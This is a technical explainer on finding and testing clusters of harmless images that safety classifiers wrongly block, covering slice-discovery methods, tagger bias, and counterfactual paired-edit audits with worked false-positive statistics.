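
The general procedure has four steps:

1. A captioning model describes a sample of the images, including some that the classifier blocked and some that passed.
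2. A language model reads the captions and proposes features that might explain the errors.
3. A vision-language model, acting as a tagger, marks which images have each feature.
4. The developer compares the false-positive rate (FPR) of images with the feature and images without it.

Suppose a developer applies this to the million harmless images in the swimwear example. Captions of blocked images include "a woman in a green bikini sits beside a hotel pool" and "two boys in swimming trunks build a sandcastle". The language model proposes two features, swimwear and a beach or pool setting, and the tagger marks both correctly.

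Each feature looks responsible when the developer checks it alone. The FPR is 20% with swimwear and 0.3% without it. For the setting, the classifier blocks 1,660 of the 28,000 beach and pool pictures (5.9%) and 0.34% of the rest. A two-by-two table separates the features:

| | Beach or pool | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 1,600 of 8,000 blocked (20%) | 400 of 2,000 blocked (20%) |
| No swimwear | 60 of 20,000 blocked (0.3%) | 2,940 of 970,000 blocked (0.3%) |

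Within each row, the setting doesn't affect the FPR. Beaches and pools had a high FPR only because 8,000 of the 28,000 pictures show swimwear. Swimwear could itself be a proxy for something else, such as bare skin, but the developer can test that only if someone proposes it.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates the whole procedure. It asks a GPT model for attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by showing the GPT model pairs of images and asking how they differ. Each image gets one tag per attribute, such as "lighting: dark". The algorithm then measures the tested model's performance on every combination of tags that at least ten images share. It drops a combination if the tested model does better on it than on a group defined by fewer of the same tags.

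Tags can pick out features that an embedding may not separate. For example, Chen and colleagues found that common errors in models that locate people's joints in photographs involved people in black clothes. But tags can produce more results than anyone can read. Combinations of three tags produced 1,086 error slices for one bear classifier and 11,357 for the smallest joint-locating model. Some of these will be due to chance unless the developer corrects for the number of tests.

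*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search before any tagging. It averages the classifier's representations of the images it judged correctly, subtracts the average for the images it got wrong, and retrieves the captions closest to the difference. For everyday photographs, GPT-4o reads the 200 closest captions and proposes features. In a test with waterbirds, these captions mentioned the ocean, which suggested that the classifier had trouble with waterbirds away from water. A developer who wants to know what blocked images have in common would instead subtract the average for correct images from the average for errors, so that the captions describe the errors.

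### Hypotheses written as sentences

Separate tags cannot express every feature. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" do not show whether the person hides the bicycle or the bicycle hides the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple therefore test whole sentences in *GH-ESD*. They designed the method for models that detect objects or trace their outlines, so it works on regions of an image as well as whole images.

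The sentences come from two sources. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, receives a short description of the task and lists reasons why a model might fail at it. A vision-language model also describes regions in a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring features into further sentences. The tagger, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether each region matches each sentence. GH-ESD turns the answer into a score between 0 and 1:

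c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the tagger's raw scores for "yes" and "no". Asking the tagger to write a number worked much worse, scoring 0.23 on the team's measure compared with 0.47.

GH-ESD then checks whether errors become more common as c rises. It sorts the regions with c above 0.5 and fits a straight line to the errors in each of several overlapping windows. It keeps the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in c.

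This test works well for features that vary by degree, such as how much of a bicycle is hidden, but it could miss the swimwear cluster. If the classifier blocks 20% of swimwear pictures whether c is 0.7 or 0.99, the true slope is zero. Chance can also produce a steep line, because a window may hold as few as five regions. For a feature that is either present or absent, a developer would learn more by comparing FPRs directly.

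The team tested GH-ESD on about 12,000 images, for which three senior researchers had defined 21 kinds of detection error. For each kind, the team found the best-matching slice and counted how many of its ten highest-scoring members belonged to that kind. Precision@10, the share that did, averaged 73% for GH-ESD and 63% for HiBug2. For detections of objects that were not there, the closest equivalent of a safety classifier's false alarm, the figures were 64% and 51%.

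GH-ESD also produced only 102 sentences, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations. The share that matched a known kind of error was 74% for the sentences and 36% for the combinations. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged these matches and had also helped write the sentences, so it may have been biased towards its own wording. The team had also replaced every error outside the 21 kinds with a correct answer, which made the test easier than real use, where a classifier makes many mistakes that fit no pattern.

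### Concepts inside the classifier

GH-ESD and HiBug2 use outside models to guess what affects a classifier's decisions. Konforti and colleagues' CB-SLICE examines the classifier's internals, but it works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute their answer from those predictions. A nudity classifier of this type might predict "swimwear", "bare chest", "hospital" and "sexual act", then use those predictions to decide whether to block the image.

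A developer can change any of these predictions by hand and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses this to measure how much each concept matters to a misclassified image:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

In this formula, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i and ŷ is the model's original output. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are its outputs with the concept set to absent or present, and D measures how much two outputs differ. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average T for each class. It then groups the misclassified images by the model's predictions for these concepts, using a mixture model like Domino's. It names each group after the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

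Comparing these predictions with the true concept labels distinguishes errors caused by a mispredicted concept from those with a different cause. In a test on bird photographs, the model mistook a group of land birds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label were waterbirds, so the wrong prediction pushed the model towards "waterbird".

The other cause is a rare combination of concepts, each of which the model predicts correctly. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the images with two 1s red. In a group of uncoloured pairs, the model recognised both digits but gave the wrong sum, because it had seen few examples of two 1s without the red.

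The two causes need different fixes. If a nudity classifier blocks a photograph of wrestlers because it wrongly predicts "sexual act", the developer should add wrestling pictures with correct concept labels to the training data. If it blocks a breast examination after correctly predicting "bare chest" and "hospital", the training data probably has too few harmless pictures with both.

The next table gives Precision@10 for the known error groups in four datasets. All the methods were applied to the same type of model, a concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together.

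| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and waterbirds | 0% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Faces | 10% | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 13% | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of digits | 5% | 50% | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in these tests because its list of concepts always included the feature behind the known errors, such as the background, the hair colour or the red colouring. The results show that it can pick the right concept from a list, but not what happens when that concept is missing. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or unreliable concept labels may make it less effective.

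To use CB-SLICE, a developer whose safety classifier is not a concept bottleneck model would have to train one, and the new model's false positives might differ from those of the classifier in use. CB-SLICE also groups only the misclassified images, so it does not give a false positive rate.

### Tests on toxicity filters

The published tests that come closest to a safety filter use text. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* replaces the list of features with an annotator, whose answers about comments train a small classifier. The classifier uses the language model Llama 3.1's internal representations of those comments. In the most effective versions, the program next shows the annotator the comments it classifies with the least confidence.

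As mentioned earlier, 2% to 10% of the membership labels were enough for competitive accuracy, but the number needed depends on the group. For the comment category "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, while a simpler classifier needed 1,000 to reach 83.0%. The categories "female" and "christian" needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share vocabulary. Accuracy for "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000. An annotator could probably teach such a program to recognise swimwear quickly, but a vaguer group such as "tasteful nudes" might take far more labels.

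Accuracy can make these results look better than they are. If 80% of the comments are outside a group, a program that always answers "outside" is right 80% of the time. People had also defined the categories in advance, so the test measures how quickly a program learns a known group, not whether it can find an unknown one.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, look for names without an annotator. They collected short, harmless comments that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B had flagged as toxic, leaving out any with offensive terms. Asking a GPT model why a comment was toxic produced only generic answers, such as that "Can you read?" belittles someone's intelligence, so they asked each model to imagine who would write the comment and in what situation. They measured which topics were more prominent in these scenarios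 than in the comments, then did the same for harmless comments that had passed. Politics, debate and conspiracy were more typical of the scenarios for flagged comments.

The team then tested some topics directly by adding an opening phrase to 5,000 harmless comments. The phrase placed each comment in a discussion about politics, the workplace, Democrats, Republicans or something neutral. Compared with the neutral phrase, the politics phrase raised the FPR by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for Llama. The Republican phrase raised it by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points for the same three models, respectively. These increases support the proposed names but are small, so a topic prominent in the scenarios may have little effect on the models' decisions.

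### Features that nobody proposes

A language model can propose only features that it connects with the task or finds in the text it receives. In the GH-ESD test, sentences based on the task description alone reached a Precision@10 of 62%, sentences based on the images reached 21%, and the two together reached 73%. Most of the combined score therefore came from failures that a language model could predict without seeing any data.

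A language model asked which harmless images a nudity classifier might wrongly block would very likely suggest swimwear, breastfeeding and classical art. It would be less likely to suggest the holes in donuts, which seem to set off Stable Diffusion's filter. Zhang and colleagues at Apple accept that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

Captions help if they mention the relevant feature. Ghosh and colleagues made two classes of artificial pictures. In one class a yellow box was always to the left of a red box, and in the other the boxes could be anywhere. The captions recorded the positions, so the language model inferred that the classifier depended on them. An ordinary caption such as "a woman in an office" would not mention a red tint or close-up framing, so a developer can ask for captions that cover colour, framing and lighting.

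LADDER can also give the language model text that does not come from the image, such as a patient's age or the technical header of a medical scan. For a safety classifier, the equivalent might be the file format or the name of the program that generated the image.

Test results can also guide further proposals. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that proposes features, designs experiments to test them and revises its proposals. When it concludes, for example, that a model favours suits in corporate settings, it tests this on new images with and without the feature. The agent can correct a poor first guess, but it must still eventually propose the right feature.

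A developer can also look at the errors that no proposed feature covers. In the swimwear example, swimwear accounts for 2,000 of the 5,000 false blocks. The other 3,000 may be random or may include a cluster nobody thought of. An embedding search over these errors and the harmless images that passed is an easy way to check.

### Errors of the tagger

A good proposal helps little if the tagger marks the wrong images. Precision@10 on one dataset stayed between 67% and 69% when Zhang and colleagues changed the language model that wrote GH-ESD's sentences, but it fell from 69% to 51% when they replaced the tagger with SigLIP, a faster model that compares embeddings.

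Occasional tagging errors can distort the measured FPR for a rare feature, because the wrongly tagged images can outnumber the correctly tagged ones. Chen and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter, since a few wrong images do not change a slice's average performance, but this is reasonable only for common features. Suppose a tagger finds 90% of the 10,000 swimwear pictures and wrongly marks 1% of the other 990,000 images. The tagged group then has 9,000 pictures with swimwear and 9,900 without. The classifier blocked about 1,830 of these 18,900 images, so the measured FPR is 9.7% instead of the 20% for swimwear pictures alone. A developer who looked at 50 of the tagged images would notice the problem, because about half would show no swimwear.

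Tagging errors can also make a cluster appear where none exists. In Leu and colleagues' audit of photographs, one classifier flagged 18.5% of 4,037 pictures of women and 0.7% of 7,069 pictures of men. If a tagger marked "suggestive pose" on 30% of the women and 5% of the men, regardless of their actual poses, the tagged pictures would have an FPR of 14.5% and the others 6.0%, so pose would seem to affect the FPR. The difference would disappear if the developer compared tagged and untagged pictures separately for women and men.

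Some evidence suggests that taggers could treat people differently by skin tone. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measures how likely vision-language models are to answer "yes" when asked whether a person in a picture has a personality trait. For people with the darkest skin, the probability of a "yes" was above average for more than 80% of negative traits. GH-ESD's score uses the same kind of probability. But personality is not visible in a picture, so the bias may be smaller for a visible feature such as swimwear than for a judgment such as "threatening" or "suggestive".

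Human labels can vary with skin tone too. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset of skin photographs that experts had labelled with visible signs of disease. Among people with the same disease, the odds of a redness label were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, and the odds of a label for darkened patches were 6.2 times as high. Annotators may have missed redness because it is harder to see on dark skin, while the difference in darkened patches may be partly real. A model trained on the labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness.

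Li and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding wrong labels on images that lacked a redness label even though their captions mentioned redness. All three did worse than a simple rule based only on how often each disease had that label. If a tagger learns from incomplete labels like these, an audit could miss a cluster of harmless medical pictures of dark skin, and a check based on the same tagger might miss it too.

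Image style could plausibly cause similar errors. Qu and colleagues found that safety classifiers generally missed more unsafe content as a painted style got stronger. A tagger trained mostly on photographs could similarly overlook swimwear in a painting. A developer should check a sample of tags by hand, separately for different skin tones and styles. The sample should include both blocked and passed images, because a tagger that makes different errors on the two will distort the FPR.

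### Names that sound right

A name can fit a group of images without describing what causes the errors. In one of GH-ESD's segmentation tests, the known problem was that models drew the outlines of partly hidden aeroplanes too large. The best-matching sentence was "airplanes with custom paint jobs". Nine of its ten highest-scoring images belonged to the known group, so it counted as a success, but collecting more pictures of painted aeroplanes would probably not fix the problem.

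People can also find a name for images that have little in common. Johnson and colleagues showed students random selections of the detector's errors alongside slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, without telling them which was which. The students' descriptions of the random selections still fitted 8.8 of the 20 images on average. A language model asked to name a similar mixture of images could easily do the same.

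To check each description, the team looked for other photographs that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random selections. Only the difference between Domino and the random selections was statistically significant.

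Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices, so a close fit did not make a description more reliable. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms are designed to select errors. For example, "dogs on beaches" would perfectly describe a slice of 20 blocked photographs of dogs on beaches, even if the classifier lets through nearly every other photograph of a dog on a beach. A developer can check for this by collecting new harmless pictures that match the name, whether or not the classifier blocks them, and measuring their FPR.

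## How does editing an image show what triggered the filter?

New pictures that match a group's name can confirm that the group has a high false-positive rate (FPR), but they cannot show that the named feature is the reason. For example, photographs of swimwear also tend to contain bare skin, water and bright sunlight. An auditor can separate these features by making a counterfactual edit, a copy of an image with only one attribute changed. If the classifier consistently passes the original and blocks the copy, something in the edit caused the block.

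*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) explains the idea with a hiring experiment. University faculty received identical résumés for a lab manager job, some under the name John and others under Jennifer. They were significantly more likely to favour John, and since only the name differed, the name must explain the gap.

Editing an image can show that the obvious explanation for a high error rate is wrong. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues studied an IBM service that classified 98.5% of light-skinned women correctly but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. They lightened the skin in photographs of 212 dark-skinned women, and only 5 of the women became correctly classified with one editing method and 9 with another. Skin tone by itself therefore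 explained few of the errors in this group. Hair length was another possible cause, because most of the misclassified women had short hair. However, classifiers given only the face, with the hair cropped out, still did worse on dark-skinned women.

### The procedure

A paired-edit test of a safety classifier has six steps:

1. Choose one attribute and write down the exact change, such as "blue shirt to red shirt".
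2. Collect many harmless images in which the change is plausible.
3. Edit each image.
4. Check that the copy is still harmless, that it shows the requested change and that nothing else is different. Discard the pairs that fail.
5. Run the classifier on both versions with the same settings, and record its decisions and, if possible, its scores.
6. Compare the two versions of each image.

The collection in step 2 should include images that the classifier passes. If every original is blocked, the edit can only remove blocks, so any random change to the image will seem to remove what triggered the filter. Step 4 should come before step 5, so that reviewers do not know the classifier's decisions.

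The check for harmlessness matters because a small edit can change whether an image is safe. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) deliberately edit an unsafe image just enough to make it safe, then test whether a guard model changes its decision, as it should. In a search for false positives, both versions should be harmless, so a good classifier should pass both.

### Counting the changed decisions

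Suppose an auditor has 500 valid pairs. The classifier blocks 30 images only after the edit and 6 only before it.

| | Edited version blocked | Edited version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocked | 4 | 6 |
| Original passed | 30 | 460 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the decision changes:

flip rate = (30 + 6) / 500 = 7.2%

The net change in the FPR counts the two directions against each other:

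net change = (30 − 6) / 500 = 4.8 percentage points

The FPR therefore rises from 2.0% to 6.8%. The flip rate and the net change are both useful, because the flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. If 18 images had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still be 7.2% but the net change would be zero. The classifier would be unstable but not biased against the edited feature.

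McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the net change. It uses only the 36 pairs on which the decision changed. If the edit favoured neither direction, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 is

p = 2 × [C(36, 0) + C(36, 1) + … + C(36, 6)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.00007

where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 36. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about 2.5 to 7.1 points.

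Pairing makes the test much more sensitive when the classifier blocks both versions of many images. Suppose the classifier had blocked both images in another 100 pairs instead of passing them. McNemar's test would give the same result, but an auditor who treated the originals and the copies as two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.08 and might dismiss the effect.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 500 pairs come from 50 photographs with ten edits each, they contain less information than pairs from 500 different photographs, and the p-value will be too small. In that case, the auditor should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole photographs, each with all its edits.

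When the classifier provides scores, the auditor can also calculate

mean score change = (1 / n) × Σᵢ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is an original image, xᵢ′ is its edited copy and n is the number of pairs. This measure also picks up changes too small to cross the threshold, such as a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 when the threshold is 0.5.

### Editing only the face

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, use paired edits to vary perceived race and gender. Their dataset, FOCUS, contains 480 images made from 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. Google's Nano Banana Pro edited each face into ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, with instructions to keep the clothes, pose, background, lighting and expression unchanged.

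The average pixel difference between the original and edited images was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits mostly changed the face, as intended. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the images it checked.

Five vision-language models then judged the pictures in three ways. They chose which of two versions of a photograph looked richer, better educated or more comfortable to approach for directions. They picked a salary range and an education level for a single picture. They also recommended a salary for a person with a given face and a standard biography.

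The models generally judged male versions richer and female versions more approachable. In the income comparisons, Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the 45 possible pairings of groups. For approachability, it did so in only 3% of pairings. Salary recommendations also varied with the face, but the size and direction of the gaps depended on the model and the occupation.

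A comparison with VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs, suggests that uncontrolled context can exaggerate a gap. When Gemini-2.5-Pro guessed salaries, the gap between its answers for women and its overall answers was 1.8 times as large in VisBias as in FOCUS. For men, the gap was 2.5 times as large. The two sets show different people, so context may not explain the whole difference. For education, some racial gaps were larger in FOCUS.

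FOCUS did not test a safety classifier or ask whether an image breaks a policy. However, the team discarded 35% of the comparisons about approachability, mostly because a model refused to answer, and the share that remained differed by about 11% between racial groups. These refusals, which Chen and colleagues treat as missing data, would be the main result in a study of over-refusal.

The same design would suit LAION's CLIP-classifier, which flagged women far more often than men and produced heatmaps centred on faces. An auditor could change a man's face to a woman's and keep his clothes and body the same. If the score rose, the face would be a cause. If the score barely moved, the auditor should look at clothing, pose and the choice of photographs.

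### Using edits to search for features

FOCUS tests attributes that its makers chose in advance. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, use edits to discover attributes as well. Their method, DiffEx, begins with a vision-language model that looks at sample images and lists features in a hierarchy, for example "mouth features", then "beard", then "Balbo beard". A diffusion model, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, adds each feature to the sample images. DiffEx then calculates the classifier's average score on the edited images:

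f(s) = (1 / N) × Σᵢ C(g(xᵢ, s))

Here g(xᵢ, s) is image i after the editor has added feature s, C is the classifier's score and N is the number of images.

Testing every feature and combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search. It scores the broadest groups of features and keeps only the best few above a threshold. It then tries their subtypes and keeps only those that score higher than the group they belong to.

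DiffEx found that glasses and facial hair made people seem older to a classifier of perceived age, and that a Balbo beard had a larger effect than a full beard. Adding a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs much more likely to choose "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training pictures. Some features had a large effect only in combination. Changing either lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect on perceived age, but changing both made the person seem much younger.

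For a safety classifier, a developer would start with harmless images, search for features that raise the harm score, and retest the strongest ones on new images. The search could miss a pair of features such as lip colour and eye make-up, because it may discard each one for having a weak effect alone before testing them together.

Kazimi and colleagues asked 35 people to identify the feature that explained an edited picture of a bird. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx, 77% with the older editing method StylEx, and 53% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. This is weak evidence for DiffEx, because participants using it also saw the name the vision-language model had given the feature.

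*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes a search that doesn't need a list, only images and the classifier's predictions. The method learns a text embedding for each predicted class, then regenerates an image using the embedding of the opposite class. A person has to work out what changed. With a safety classifier, regenerating an allowed image so that it gets blocked could easily make it harmful, so a reviewer would have to discard many of the results.

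### Edits that change too much

The main objection to paired edits is that editing models often change more than they were asked to. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six models on about a million images. On average, the models made 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. Several changed a person's hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the hairstyle. All six made more unrequested changes to pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and older people.

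Skin tone is particularly likely to change by accident. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three open editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner. No instruction mentioned skin colour, but two vision-language models judged that 62% to 71% of the edited pictures, depending on the editor, had lighter skin than the original. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Black and Indian people and 44% for those of white people. Human raters also found significant differences between racial groups, although they saw less lightening on average than the models.

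Such changes can mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor asks for a red shirt and the editor also lightens the person's skin. In Leu and colleagues' audit, all three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often, so the lighter skin could cause new blocks that the auditor blames on the shirt. The shirt's effect might also look largest for Black people, because the editor changed their skin most often.

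An edit can also change clothing, background or lighting unintentionally. For example, an instruction to make a man look like a woman may give him a lower neckline or softer light, and either could raise a nudity score.

Editing tools can also leave traces that people hardly notice. Many diffusion editors compress the whole image, edit the compressed version and rebuild it, which slightly alters even the untouched background. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) compressed and rebuilt real photographs this way without editing them. One detector of AI-generated images classified 91% of them as fake.

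A safety classifier has a different task and may ignore such traces. But some safety classifiers do worse on AI-generated images than on photographs, so an auditor should not assume that the traces have no effect.

### Sham edits and edits in both directions

A sham edit sends the image through the same editor but leaves the attribute essentially unchanged, for example by replacing a blue shirt with another blue shirt. Any effect of a sham edit must come from the editor. Suppose that in the example of 500 pairs, sham edits raise the FPR from 2.0% to 3.6%. The editing process then accounts for 1.6 points of the 4.8-point rise, and the red shirt accounts for the other 3.2. McNemar's test on the sham-edited and red-shirt versions would show whether chance could explain those 3.2 points.

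*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) formalizes this idea. A perfect editor returns the same image when no change is requested, and returns the original when a second edit reverses the first. The distance between the actual and expected images measures how far a real editor falls short. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) warns that an editor that always returns the original would pass both tests, so an auditor must also check that the requested change appears.

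For the same reason, a sham edit should redraw about as much of the picture as the real one. If it barely changes the image, it will leave fewer traces than the real edit and make it look as if editing alone doesn't affect the filter.

Editing in both directions is another way to separate the attribute from the traces. The auditor turns blue shirts red in one set of photographs and red shirts blue in another. If red causes blocks, the FPR should rise in the first set and fall in the second. If traces cause them, it should rise in both. When the two effects simply add up and are equally strong in both sets,

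effect of red = (change when adding red − change when removing red) / 2

effect of editing = (change when adding red + change when removing red) / 2

When adding red raises the result by 4.8 points and removing it lowers the result by 1.6 points, the effect of red is 3.2 points and the effect of editing itself is 1.6 points.

Neither control rules out the effect of an unrequested change that always accompanies the requested one. For example, if the editor adds lipstick whenever it makes a face look female and removes it whenever it makes a face look male, gender will appear to affect the classifier in both directions even if the classifier responds only to lipstick.

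### Masks, human checks and several editors

A mask marks the region of an image that may change. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used masks to make 60 pairs of images for a study of how vision-language models reach safety verdicts. The typical mask covered under 3% of the picture. Their image editor had also altered pixels outside the intended region, so they pasted the original pixels back outside the mask. This removes accidental changes to the background, but traces of the editing remain inside the mask. *Order within Chaos* (2026) notes that masked editing can also leave visible seams at the mask's edge.

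An automatic check can reject edits that spread too far beyond the target region. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside the target region and less than 30% of those outside. About 20% of the edits that fail pass on a second attempt. The 30% limit is too loose for auditing a safety classifier, because an edit could replace a quarter of the background and still pass.

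People notice changes that a pixel count misses, such as a smile that has become flirtatious. Helbling and colleagues first had a vision-language model answer about five yes-or-no questions per edit on what should and should not have changed, and 72% of the edits failed. People then checked the edits that passed and rejected 23% of them. At these rates, an auditor would need about 2,300 attempts to get 500 valid pairs.

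Making that many edits is now cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which uses edited images for training, reports an 87% success rate with a newer editor. It also reports that 5,079 attempts took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan. Human review is likely to cost far more.

Besides accepting or rejecting a pair, reviewers can record what each image shows. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) had people record which attributes they saw in each generated face, so the analysis could use the changes that had occurred instead of the ones requested. Auditors should also count the discarded pairs by group, because if edits of dark-skinned men fail most often, the remaining pairs will provide the least evidence about them.

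Repeating the test with another image editor can show whether a result depends on the first one. Chen and colleagues repeated part of their study with an OpenAI editor, using 12 of the photographs. The overall size of the differences between groups was similar, but for salary guesses by Gemini and Qwen, the gender gap went in the same direction with both editors in only half of the occupations, which is no better than chance. With two photographs per occupation, this could be noise, but the gaps for single occupations need more evidence.

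The team also found that the gender gap in the models' guesses was about a third larger when the edited face did not match the gender of the body. The gap remained when the two matched, so the mismatch was not the main cause. An audit of a nudity classifier should make the same comparison, because a female face on a bare male chest is unusual and could get an unusual score.

### Shirt colour, skin tone and art style

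Shirt colour is the easiest of these three attributes to isolate, and it doesn't require a generative editor. A segmentation program can outline the shirt, and ordinary image software can then shift its hue while keeping the folds and shadows and leaving every pixel outside the shirt unchanged. White and black shirts are harder because their brightness must change as well. With a few hundred photographs, this method could provide the controlled test of clothing colour that published research lacks.

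Skin tone is harder to isolate because it is easy to confuse with lighting. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes 150 photographs of one African American man or woman. Software rated the skin in most of the originals as light, largely because of overexposure, and gave mostly darker ratings after colour correction. A classifier may therefore respond to an edit that brightens the skin as it would to a change of exposure. As a control, the auditor can brighten the background by the same amount and leave the skin unchanged.

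Skin also varies in hue, from red to yellow. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) found in *Beyond Skin Tone* that classifiers tended to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine and people with redder skin as more likely to be smiling. The effect of lightness seems to conflict with Muthukumar and colleagues' result, but the two studies tested different classifiers, and an edit can shift scores slightly without changing many decisions. An auditor should change lightness and hue separately and report both the mean score change and the flip rate. The mask must also include the hands, arms and legs, or the edited person's skin will be two different colours.

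Art style is the hardest to isolate because it affects the whole picture, so a mask cannot protect any part of the image, and traces left by the editing tool are mixed with the style. Turning a photograph into an oil painting changes texture, colour, detail and realism together. It can also make nudity less explicit, so the policy might treat the two versions differently.

The best sham edit regenerates the photograph as a photograph, using the same editor at the same strength. If an auditor then finds an effect, they can conclude that redrawing the image as an oil painting changes the classifier's decisions, but they cannot tell which part of the style is responsible. Testing several styles that share one property, such as flat colour or visible brushstrokes, would narrow down the cause.

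### Edits that a service refuses

Commercial editing services have their own safety filters, which may block the edits an auditor needs. *MIRAGE* (2026) protects photographs by altering them so that these services refuse to edit them. It found that the services moderate sexually explicit content most strictly. Requests to add swimwear or change a neckline could therefore fail even when the result would be harmless.

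Refusals can hide the effect under study if the editor's filter has the same bias as the classifier. Suppose the service in the 500-pair example refuses 20 of the 30 edits that would have led to a new block. That leaves 480 pairs, of which 10 become blocked and 6 become unblocked. The net rise falls from 4.8 points to 0.8, and the exact p-value is 0.45, so a real cluster looks like chance.

An auditor can often avoid the problem by running an open editor, such as Qwen-Image-Edit, on their own computer, or by using ordinary image software for colour changes. If a commercial service is the only option, the auditor should report how many edits the service refused for each group and direction of change. A refused edit should count as missing data, because treating it as an unchanged decision would make the classifier look fairer than it is.

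## Which methods recover real groups, and how is a finding tested?

A paired edit can show that a feature changes a classifier's decisions, but a developer first has to find the right feature. Researchers usually score slice discovery methods on errors they planted themselves, because they then know which groups a method should find. The best methods find many planted groups on some tests and few on others, and some of the groups they suggest are misleading. A developer should therefore treat the results as candidates and test each one on new images.

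### The Domino benchmark

The largest of these tests appears in *Domino*. The team built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one known group on which the model did badly. Photographs made up 984 of the settings, chest X-rays 221 and recordings of brain activity 30. The team planted the errors in three ways:

- **Rare groups.** One kind of image made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
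- **Misleading correlations.** The team selected images so that an unrelated feature often appeared with the label.
- **Wrong labels.** The team mislabelled 1% to 30% of one kind of image.

A setting counted only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted group than on other images. Each slice discovery method then received the data and the model, but not the group labels. It succeeded if one of its slices matched the group closely enough, as measured by Precision@10, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the group.

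Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The paper also reports that Domino produced the group's exact name in 35% of settings. In the detailed naming results mentioned earlier, which cover only photographs and accept synonyms, the right name was among Domino's first ten suggestions in 49% to 57% of cases.

The scoring is lenient in some ways. It uses the best match among all the slices a method returns, so returning many worthless slices does not lower the score. It also counts only the first ten images.

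A method can score well without finding any pattern. One baseline sorted images only by their true label and the model's decision, which puts all the false positives into one group. This baseline beat Domino in the tests on misleading correlations in photographs. Most errors in those tests probably belonged to the planted group, so almost any ten errors would have matched it well. In the earlier swimwear example, only two in five false positives show swimwear, so the same baseline would score about 40%.

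### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones because each planted group matches an existing label. People can name the feature the group shares, and an embedding probably represents it. A real group might share something less obvious, such as close-up framing.

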